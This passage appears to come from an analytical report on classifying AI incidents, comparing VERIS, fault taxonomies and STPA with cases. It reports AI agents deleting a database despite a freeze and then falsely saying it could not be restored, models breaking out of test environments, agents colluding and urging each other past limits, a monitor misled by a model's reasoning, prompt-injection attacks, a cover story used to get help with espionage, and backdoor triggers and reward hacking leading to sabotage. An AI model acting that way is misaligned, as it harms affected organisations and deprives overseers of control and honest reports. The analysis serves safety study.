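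But three of the dimensions (polarity, reach and order) offer a remedy for only one of their two answers. For the other answer, the reader has to rely on the remaining dimensions. Asking more questions also creates more chances for doubtful answers. For example, the paper classes attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "internalized" in reach, meaning that the harm mostly stays with those directly involved. That classification is hard to reconcile with a biological attack that spreads disease to strangers.

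### Fault classes and security breaches

Computing researchers had already distinguished wanting to cause harm from acting deliberately. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies faults, the underlying causes of failures in computer systems, from several viewpoints. Two of these are objective (malicious or not) and intent (deliberate or not). An engineer who knowingly picks a riskier design because it is cheaper creates a fault that is deliberate but not malicious, while one who mistypes a number creates a fault that is neither.

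This distinction would have helped with the one-second braking delay in Uber's test car, which was hard to place in HFACS. The delay was a deliberate choice with no malicious objective. The AI scheme would class both it and the mistyped number as "accident", although the delay requires a review of design decisions and the mistyped number requires a check on typing errors.

Not every question applies to every fault. A natural fault, such as a defect that develops in a chip, involves no intent, so Avižienis and colleagues use 31 combinations of answers rather than every arithmetically possible one. They group these into development, physical and interaction faults, which partly overlap because a hardware fault can arise during development. Even a scheme with carefully separated questions may need broader names for everyday use, and those names can overlap.

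People who record security breaches constantly face mixed cases. Many use VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, which sorts threat actions into seven kinds: malware, hacking, social (such as tricking an employee), misuse, physical, error and environmental. Every incident involves at least one action, and most involve several, often of different kinds.

The simplest way to use VERIS is to answer yes or no for each kind, such as whether there was evidence of misuse of privileges and whether an error led to the incident. Suppose an administrator leaves a folder of customer records open by mistake, and a curious colleague copies it. Both answers are yes, so nobody has to decide whether the breach was really misuse or an error. The company can correct the folder's settings and deal with the colleague. VERIS has a separate question about whether the people involved were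 outsiders, insiders or partners, with another option for an actor of unknown kind.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS methodology* describes misuse as "unapproved use of access", which doesn't require anyone to want harm. If the water company's rules required approvals to stay on, the operator who turned them off to save money would probably count as misusing her access, though she isn't a misuser in the AI scheme. Totals for "misuse" from security records and from AI incident records are therefore not comparable.

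VERIS has the same limitation as the "both" class. Its codes record what was present in an incident, but not which actor did what. An entry with an external actor, malware and a server doesn't mean that the actor put the malware on the server. VERIS users can model those connections, but its documentation describes this as "non-trivial" and more than most incident reports need.

Sometimes it is better to split the incident. Verizon's *This framework ain't big enough for the both of us* discusses a breach with two victims, which researchers enter as two linked records. The first can then deal with preventing malware at one victim, and the second with stronger login checks at the other. The same could work for the water company and its supplier. One record would cover how the developer trained the agent, and a linked one how the company let an operator switch off approvals.

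### Costs

The most obvious drawback is the number of combinations. Three questions with three possible answers each, as in the MIT scheme, have 27 combinations. The seven dimensions have 192, because six have two answers and one has three. If the database's 988 incidents were spread evenly over 192 combinations, each would contain about five, too few to show a trend. Slattery and colleagues' first version had 80 combinations, and simplifying it to 27 removed the distinction between "both" and "unclear". Publishing a separate total for each question keeps the numbers large but hides how the answers combine. For example, separate totals would not show that 127 incidents were labelled both "AI" and "intentional".

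Another problem is that some questions may be impossible to answer. The operator may deny everything, and the log may fit both a misread alarm and a silenced one. Investigators can add "unknown" as an answer, and every record will still have exactly one set of answers. But the classes then partly describe what the investigators know, so a new witness's testimony can move a record from one class to another even though the event is the same.

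When nobody can tell whether a missing laptop was stolen, VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* says to record a loss, a kind of error, unless there is good reason to suspect theft. The reason given is that devices go missing through carelessness far more often than through theft. This default is sensible for laptops because years of records support it. It would be risky for an AI agent that silenced an alarm, because nobody has comparable records of how often such behaviour is an innocent error. If misalignment is rare but dangerous, a default of "error" would also hide the cases that matter most.

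Recording the investigator's confidence seems safer. Sidhu and colleagues describe a scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which marks every label for an AI incident as "known" or "potential". A more detailed version would score each possible label for relevance. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) proposes this as future work, because its language models currently have to choose one label per incident in each taxonomy. Scores would show when two labels both fit, but someone would still have to decide how high a score must be to act on it.

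Separate questions are least helpful to someone who has to act immediately. If the water supply fails at night, the engineer on call can't interview the operator or examine the agent's training before she responds. She could assume the answer to every open question is "yes", suspend the operator's access and take the agent off the pumps. That protects against both a saboteur and a misaligned agent, but it may leave nobody who can run the pumps. A single label would make her decision simpler, but only if someone had already worked out which label was correct.

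She may do better to ask questions in order, an idea from Critch and Russell, and start with the one whose answer would change her next step. That night, the first question is probably whether the agent is still overriding its alarms, which she can check from the control room. She can ask about the operator's motives once the water is back on.

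## Explaining accidents by failed controls instead of types of fault

When the water company's engineer checks whether the agent is still overriding its alarms, she is checking a control that has stopped working, and she can act on the answer without knowing whose fault it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks safety work in general should start with failed controls. In her view, losses happen when a system fails to enforce the constraints that keep it safe, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well. On that view, investigators who first sort events by who erred or who meant harm start in the wrong place, because they look for a culprit before asking which control should have prevented the loss.

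### One control loop

Leveson calls her accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas build it out of control loops. One of their examples, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft, has all the parts of a loop:

- The controller was the landing software.
- The control action was the command to shut down the descent engines, which the software had to give as soon as the craft touched down.
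- The feedback came from very sensitive sensors on the landing legs.
- The process model, meaning the controller's picture of the thing it controls, included whether the craft had landed.

The sensors gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal for them, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The process model therefore changed to "landed" while the craft was still 40 metres up, and the software cut the engines.

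Leveson and Thomas conclude that no component failed. This is even clearer in another of their cases, in which a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Ferries moved the cars with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson and Thomas say that Reason's Swiss cheese model and HFACS treat an accident as a chain of failures, and they think such models miss cases like these. That is a little unfair, since one could say that whoever wrote the lander's requirements made a mistake. But an investigator would find that mistake only by asking what the software needed to know, which is a question about the control loop.

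### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Leveson derived a method for finding hazards, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), from this model. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control loops, look for control actions that could cause a hazard, and only at the end ask why a controller might take such an action.

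Leveson and Thomas advise against using words like "unintended" and "accidental" when describing a hazard, because they consider such words ambiguous and want the description to cover every possible cause. An analyst who writes "the agent accidentally deletes records" leaves out cases where an attacker causes the deletion.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to tidy its customer database. Employees type requests, and the agent turns them into commands that the database runs immediately. The agent deletes the records of 40,000 current customers, and the shop has no backup. Under STPA, the delete command could be unsafe in four ways.

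| How the command is unsafe | Example at the shop |
| --- | --- |
| The agent doesn't give it | A customer asks the shop to erase her data, as the law allows, and the agent leaves it in place |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | It deletes the records of current customers |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It deletes old records before copying them to a new system |
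| The command stops too soon or goes on too long | A job to clear test accounts carries on into the real ones |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types "provably complete", a much stronger claim to coverage than anyone makes for misuse, misalignment and accident. But an event's type can depend on how the controller gives the command. If an aircraft's braking is one continuous command, ending it early belongs to the fourth type. If the controller sends separate "start" and "stop" commands, the same event belongs to the third. This doesn't trouble Leveson and Thomas, because the analyst finds the problem either way. The types serve as prompts rather than as a diagnosis, since nobody chooses a remedy from the type alone. Even with a complete list of types, the analyst may not think of every situation in which deleting a record would do harm.

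A safe command can also be carried out incorrectly. The agent might send the right instruction, but the database might apply it to the wrong table. STPA treats such cases separately because the controller did nothing unsafe.

### From the user to the regulator

The agent controls the database, but other controllers are above it. Each has its own beliefs about what is happening below it, and at the shop each had them wrong.

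| Controller | Its control actions | What it believed | Feedback it lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User (an employee) | Requests to the agent | The job affected only a few accounts | A count of the records before deletion |
| Deployer (the shop) | Permissions, approvals, backups | The agent would ask before any large deletion | A log of how much it was deleting |
| Developer | Training, default settings, instructions to deployers | Shops keep their own backups | Reports of near misses from shops |
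| Regulator | Rules on safeguards and reporting | Existing data rules were enough for agents | Any reports about deletions by agents |

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) models AI governance in this way, with layers that run from technical risk assessments through human operators to service agreements and regulation. Leveson and Thomas stress that the diagram shows only who can send commands to whom. A lower layer may not obey a higher one, so the diagram can also be used for an agent that may ignore its instructions.

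At the bottom of the shop's chain, nothing stood between the agent's command and permanent erasure. At least three different stories could have ended there:

- A stranger sends a complaint containing a hidden instruction to delete every record, and the agent follows it.
- The developer's training rewarded the agent for reducing the number of duplicate records, and the agent has learned that deleting both copies reduces the number fastest.
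- An employee asks the agent to remove accounts that have been inactive since January, and the agent assumes the wrong year.

Most people would call these three cases misuse, misalignment and an accident. A rule that holds deleted records for 30 days before erasing them would have saved the data in all three. The shop could add the rule the same day, the developer could make it the default for every customer, and a regulator could require it.

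In STPA, the analyst still has to ask why the controller acted as it did, but only at the last step, and there the three stories differ again. Besides physical failure, Leveson and Thomas give three reasons: an unsafe input from another controller, a flawed control algorithm (the rule by which a controller picks its actions) and a flawed process model. The stranger's instruction is roughly an unsafe input, the bad reward produced a flawed control algorithm, and the wrong year is a flaw in the agent's process model, its picture of the task.

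The analyst also has to decide what to include in the system. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. The shop has some control over permissions and backups but not over how the developer trains the model, so an analysis by the shop alone would probably lead to a better backup and leave the reward unchanged.

### Attempts to apply this to AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published scenario in which an AI company does its own research with an agent it doesn't fully trust, and the agent might leak secret code. For one of 18 hazards, Mylius chose four unsafe control actions and worked out how each might come about. In one case, staff put off shutting the agent down because of commercial pressure, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, a software bug leaves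 the agent's memory intact after a reset. The agent might also store information where nobody checks, or talk a human auditor into approving suspicious work.

Under the usual categories, these causes would be classed as structural risk, accident and misalignment, and would probably go to different teams. Mylius could group them because each weakens a control over the same hazard. The auditor's case also has two causes of different kinds. The agent has a channel for persuading the auditor, and the auditor is open to persuasion. Closing the channel would help even if nobody knew whether the agent intended to deceive.

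This demonstrated the method without testing it. Mylius found causes that the original safety argument had not made explicit, but that argument was only a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also grants that other systematic methods might have produced similar results. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) has the broader aim of providing a framework of the factors that could lead to loss of control over AI systems, but it too demonstrates its framework on a single example, an intelligence agency's surveillance system.

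The evidence from outside AI is more encouraging, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the method. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They refer readers to STPA workshops for some of these comparisons. Finding more possible causes also doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Finding them earlier, according to the pilot, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but this was a judgement in hindsight and concerned the service's reliability.

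Mylius hopes language models could take over some of the work, since STPA breaks it into small, checkable steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that such a tool is itself a safety-relevant system, and runs STPA on it.

Ezell and colleagues stay closer to a chain of causes, in which system and contextual factors lead to an agent's cognitive error. For a hidden instruction like the stranger's, they would record weak input filtering as a system factor and the malicious text as a contextual one, so the developer and the deployer would each have something to fix. Their main addition concerns feedback in the control loop. They ask developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools for investigators. The framework is a proposal, illustrated with examples.

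Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw six lessons from past disasters that they think AI developers have not learned: organisations misjudge risk, reward the wrong things, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators. As an example of the last, they recall that factory owners and machine designers once blamed injuries on workers' "misuse", meaning that workers had handled a machine wrongly without intending harm. Blaming misuse drew attention away from the machine. Machines were eventually redesigned so that workers had to perform the safe act before they could continue. Kroll, Smart and colleagues think the safety driver in the Uber crash was similarly blamed for the failures of a larger system.

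Kroll and colleagues contradict Reason's account of Chernobyl, in which the operators deliberately broke safety procedures. They write that the operators insisted they had followed procedure, and that investigators found no departure from it. If experts still disagree about whether one of the most studied disasters involved violations, an investigator should hesitate to make the remedy depend on classifying an act as a violation. On either account, the reactor's design let the operators bring it into a state from which it could explode.

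Kroll and colleagues argue from past cases and don't test their argument. They also say it is an open question whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI, partly because developers train AI systems from examples instead of specifying them step by step. This matters for the control algorithm, because the shop can't read its agent's rule for deleting records the way engineers could read the lander's rule for shutting down its engines.

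*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* helps explain why controls that once worked stop working. It derives four mechanisms from *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier successes, information that doesn't reach the people who could act on it, and overseers who lose their independence. At the shop, a year of harmless clean-ups might persuade a manager to drop the approval step. The paper describes its contribution as conceptual rather than empirical, and acknowledges that its cases show how such drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. It proposes a test in which AI companies loosening their safety policies after competitors' moves suggests drift, while revising them after new safety findings suggests learning.

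### Adversaries adapt

Some writers who accept much of the system-safety view still use intent to classify hazards. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) recommends that view to AI researchers and rejects the search for a single root cause, but it defines a "threat" as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability.

They had a good reason to, because an adversary, unlike a random fault, responds to a control. The 30-day hold would protect the shop from an agent that assumes the wrong year. But a stranger who learns about the hold can add a second hidden instruction telling the agent to empty the holding area too. An agent trying to reduce the number of records might do the same if the held ones still count. Having a holding area is enough to protect against an error, but to protect against an adversary, it has to be somewhere the agent has no permission to touch.

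Adding more checks doesn't remove the difference. Suppose the shop has two checks that each miss one bad deletion in a hundred. If they fail independently, about one ordinary error in 10,000 gets past both. But an attacker who finds one wording that fools both can use it every time.

System-safety researchers have replied to this objection by extending the method to security. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed STPA-Sec, which focuses on the structure that let the system become vulnerable rather than the threat. Leveson and Thomas use the same early steps for safety and security, and ask only at the end how an adversary could have introduced a flaw or tampered with a command or feedback. In their aircraft example, the automatic brakes may not engage after landing because the wheels slide on a wet runway and turn too slowly, so the controller treats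 the plane as still in the air. An adversary who faked a low wheel speed would cause the same error, and the controller would again fail to send the brake command.

They also don't rely on the kind of probability calculation that an attacker invalidates. STPA is a worst-case method, and an analyst may not remove an unsafe action from the list just because a safeguard already exists. The shop's list would include "Both checks approve a harmful deletion" however unlikely that was.

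The reply is convincing about how to find missing controls, since the shop can notice that deletion is irreversible without considering anyone's motives. It is less convincing about how strong a control has to be. Moving the holding area out of the agent's reach is cheap, so the shop may as well assume an adversary. But having a person examine every deletion is expensive, and whether that is worth paying for depends on how likely an attacker or a misaligned agent is.

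*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* also criticizes the security version for neglecting problems that concern security but not safety, such as the confidentiality of data, and for giving analysts too little guidance. The handbook lists leaks of sensitive information among its sample losses, so the problem may be more with the guidance than with the theory. *SAFE and Secure* describes another hazard analysis, which combines a model of adversaries with a list of ordinary faults by sorting both according to their immediate effect on a component. Analysts can then record that a message arrived late before they know whether a fault or an attacker delayed it.

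The hold protects customer records whatever caused the deletion, but intent also matters for what the shop does next. An agent that has learned to pursue the wrong target will pursue it in its other work, where there may be no hold, whereas an agent that once assumed the wrong year may need only a clearer date format. The shop can install the hold before anyone knows why the agent deleted the records, but it should find out before letting the same agent issue refunds.

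## AI incidents that fit more than one category or none

In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, the company, the user and outside observers gave different causes. One company changed its explanation within six weeks.

### A fairly clean case of misuse

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of important decisions. The attackers had told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests.

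People wanted this harm and Anthropic didn't, so the case meets every definition of misuse. If Claude helped because the cover story deceived it, as Anthropic said, the cause lay outside the model and the case is only misuse. If Claude recognised the requests as attacks and helped anyway, the case is also misalignment, as Filan pointed out about hackers' requests in general.

Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and improved its detection. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company doesn't rely on the model refusing every time, because people can trick any model into ignoring its safety training. Anthropic's investigators look at many prompts together, since a request to scan for vulnerabilities could come from an attacker or a defender. This works whether or not the cover story fooled Claude, so the remaining doubt about how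 to classify the incident does little harm.

Once investigators have established intent, they can turn to other questions. In a later threat report on abuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) tries to measure how much more harm the attackers did with AI than they could have done without it.

### When the attacker isn't the user

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let an outsider use an email to make the assistant reveal private data. An attack would involve a sender who might intend harm, a user who had done nothing wrong, and an assistant that acted on text it should only have read. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025 and said no customers had been affected.

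Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in which someone did lose money. An outsider reached a trading agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make the agent move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

Both cases are misuse if misuse means harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. They fit less well under Google DeepMind's definition, in which the user instructs the system to do harm. The difference matters for safeguards, because a customer check on the trading agent's owner, who was the victim, would have found an honest customer.

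It is less clear whether such an agent is also misaligned. Its developer would not want it to treat a stranger's text as an order, but the agent may just be bad at telling orders from information. The same doubt applies to the glue-on-pizza case.

Wang and colleagues classify incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it, so they don't have to choose between these categories. They put the trading case under "limited visibility", meaning people can't tell what an agent is doing or about to do. That label suggests showing the owner every pending transfer, a remedy that neither "misuse" nor "misalignment" brings to mind.

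### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without permission. The agent nevertheless deleted his live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies. It then reported that it had done this "without permission during an active code and action freeze", and said it had panicked. It also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

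Lemkin blamed the agent for ignoring him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible, which implies that the fault lay at least partly in the access Replit had given the agent.

Nobody wanted the data deleted, so the deletion was an accident in the broad sense. It was also misalignment if the agent was aware of the freeze and overrode it to continue its work. If the agent had lost track of the instruction when it chose its next step, the deletion was closer to what Reason calls a lapse. We can't tell which happened from the agent's confession, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, such as the "I panicked" a person would offer.

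Replit's remedies didn't depend on whether the agent forgot the freeze or disregarded it. Masad announced a separation between development and production databases, easier restoration from backups, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The separation would have protected Lemkin's data in either case. A case like this supports Leveson's approach of starting with the missing control.

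Wang and colleagues think that in all such incidents, what people can see, stop or undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model, so the same model can fail differently on the same task. Another of their cases is Amazon's Kiro agent, which inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. With ordinary permissions, the same agent might have made the same bad decision without causing an outage.

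### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that encouraged dependence and validated his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed its safety testing and failed to warn users. In its answer that November, as NBC News reported, OpenAI argued that Raine's misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It cited terms that require parental consent for minors and forbid users to bypass safeguards, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These claims come from the two sides' pleadings and are not court findings.

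"Misuse" means something different here than in the espionage case. In product liability law, it is roughly the use of a product in a way its maker could not reasonably have foreseen. Such use limits the maker's responsibility, even if the user isn't malicious. The usual AI definition might still apply if read literally, since it covers harm that a person intentionally causes and doesn't exclude harm to oneself. But it is a poor guide to protecting a teenager in distress because the category is built around attackers.

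The family's account doesn't fit neatly either. Shah and colleagues class sycophancy as misalignment, which would apply if training had made ChatGPT agree with users in ways OpenAI didn't want. But the family alleges that OpenAI chose features that kept people talking. If so, the system did what its developer wanted, and the case resembles what Critch and Russell call willful indifference. In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This third explanation sounds like an ordinary malfunction.

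The court can decide the case without choosing among the AI categories. It has to decide questions such as whether the design was defective and whether OpenAI could have foreseen this use, and more than one party can be responsible. Meanwhile, OpenAI acted on several of the explanations by introducing parental controls, starting work on estimating users' ages, and changing how its models respond to signs of distress. The first two measures limit who uses the product and how, while the third changes the product itself.

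### Anthropic revises its explanation

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

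The models had been taking a standard kind of hacking test, in which they had to find a hidden piece of data at a fictional company. Anthropic had switched off some safeguards to measure their abilities. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests had left a connection open. Anthropic considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", while granting that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), similarly classes the event as a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments.

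By 9 September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and revised its explanation. It now attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Recklessness is a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

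The evidence about why the models acted had changed. Researchers had restarted the models partway through the original runs, altered the information available to them, and observed whether they acted differently. The three models they studied in depth responded differently from one another. The last column below is an interpretation, since Anthropic describes all three as misaligned to varying degrees.

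| Model | How it described its target | What the re-runs showed | Closest description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | As simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real | Clearer signs of reality made little difference, and only unambiguous proof made it stop | Misalignment |
| Internal research model | As a copy of the internet, until it concluded that the target was real and stopped | In most re-runs it continued the attack | Partly an error, with a lucky ending |
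| Claude Opus 4.7 | As a real company that it assumed was part of the exercise | It was much less likely to proceed when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Recklessness |

A single label for "the Anthropic incidents" would hide these differences, as well as a practical problem with Mythos 5. Anthropic tried out new monitors that look for dangerous behaviour in a model's written reasoning, but they missed this incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. Clearer information should have stopped the model if it was honestly mistaken, but mostly didn't, so a monitor has to judge a model's actions separately from its stated beliefs.

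Anthropic did not fully withdraw the first explanation, and still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses this point and attributes the incidents to a false premise in the test rather than a model deciding to break out. The two explanations are compatible, because either a closed connection or a model that stopped to check whether it was attacking a real company would have prevented the harm.

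Another test helps to separate them. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the access was deliberate, misconfiguration can't fully explain such behaviour. The result is only weak evidence about ordinary use, because the institute had asked the model to attack something and the usual safeguards were off. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

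Anthropic's changes address both explanations. It set requirements for outside testing partners and strengthened the test environments. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. For the models, it added pre-release tests for this behaviour and expanded its alignment training. In a simulated version of the problem, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well that result applies to real systems.

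### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

News reports gave the OpenAI incident conflicting labels within two days. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used the language of misalignment, while the headline of Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) used the language of accidents. The accident label fits OpenAI's staff, who did not intend the break-in, and the misalignment label fits the agents, who took deliberate steps towards it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the access was "arguably unauthorized", then treated the goal as more important.

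In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gives several causes for the incident. It describes agents that cheated by looking for answers outside the test, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals, and it calls all of this behavior misaligned. It also blames itself for running the tests without safeguards that protect its public products and for responding slowly to early signs.

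The tests made the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The people who run a test make a mistake when they reward an agent for success but give it no good way to report that a task is broken, but the resulting behaviour can still be misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition.

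The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure also depended on the setting. It fell by a factor of more than 100 in a later test, when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. So "misaligned" described these models much better in one setup than in the other, which is a problem for the view that misalignment is a fixed property of a model.

It is also hard to establish whether anyone foresaw the harm. An OpenAI team had noticed the unauthorised communication and some forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this as a failure to act on warnings. But OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what the communication meant. The people with the knowledge were apparently not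 the ones with the authority to stop the tests, and recording only whether "someone" foresaw the harm would miss this main problem.

The agents also misled each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Attackers exploit the same weakness with hidden instructions, but no malicious person was involved here. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

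The harm could be called structural because it grew out of interaction among many agents, and replacing one agent with a better-behaved one probably wouldn't have prevented it. But OpenAI controlled all the agents and could have stopped the tests by itself, so at the level of companies the harm doesn't meet the usual criterion for structural risk, much like the Uber crash.

OpenAI assigned remedies to each cause. It is training models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and to distrust unauthorized instructions. It has isolated its test environments more strictly and now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before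 the break-in.

### A false tip to the police

A different problem arises when an AI system misbehaves but does almost no damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of this behaviour: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions on data, and getting around the limits of a browsing tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says their effects were minimal.

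In one such incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as Anthropic had instructed. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the department learned of the tip only on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic got in touch. The police replied that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information.

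Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This explains the evasion of data restrictions well, but it explains the tip less well, because filling in forms was the sort of thing the model had been told to do. A model assigned to act on random pages of the live web was likely to reach one where acting was a bad idea. Both the model's poor judgement and the designer's choice of assignment probably contributed to the tip.

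Strictly, though, the tip fits none of the three categories, because all three are defined as kinds of harm and a form in a spam folder did hardly any. It was a near miss, which Reason would call a "free lesson". Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. If incident collections include only harm that has occurred, they will leave out cases like this one, even though the same behaviour on a website that screened submissions less strictly could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

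Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, which treats the tip as misalignment. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which would have prevented the tip however it was classified.

### Bad training examples and broad misalignment

A person can also create a misaligned system by training it for a narrow purpose, as Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

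On eight questions selected for the test, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous advice and praise for AI rule over humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Because of how the questions were chosen, the same rate should not be expected in everyday conversation. The effect was also weaker in some other models.

In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone wasn't enough. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the examples, perhaps that it was the kind of assistant that deceives people.

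Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared. Misaligned answers to the same questions rose to about 50% with the phrase and fell below 0.1% without it. A company testing such a model without knowing the phrase would conclude that nothing was wrong.

Later work reproduced the effect with other data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect even in a very small model, with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers also found the effect, and reported that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

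An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 had a related result, though it wasn't a replication, because the training rewarded success at coding tasks instead of supplying bad examples. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, after the model learned to cheat on the tasks, it began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though no one had trained it to do these things. When the researchers told the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As in the security class control, the same behaviour generalised differently when the training presented it as acceptable.

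Suppose a criminal fine-tunes a coding assistant to slip flaws into customers' software, and the assistant also starts giving customers dangerous medical advice. The flawed software is misuse, because the criminal wanted it. The medical advice is harder to classify. It looks like misalignment, because the criminal didn't ask for it and both the criminal and the original developer might reject it, but it resulted from misuse. Recording the two harms separately helps, as long as the records are linked.

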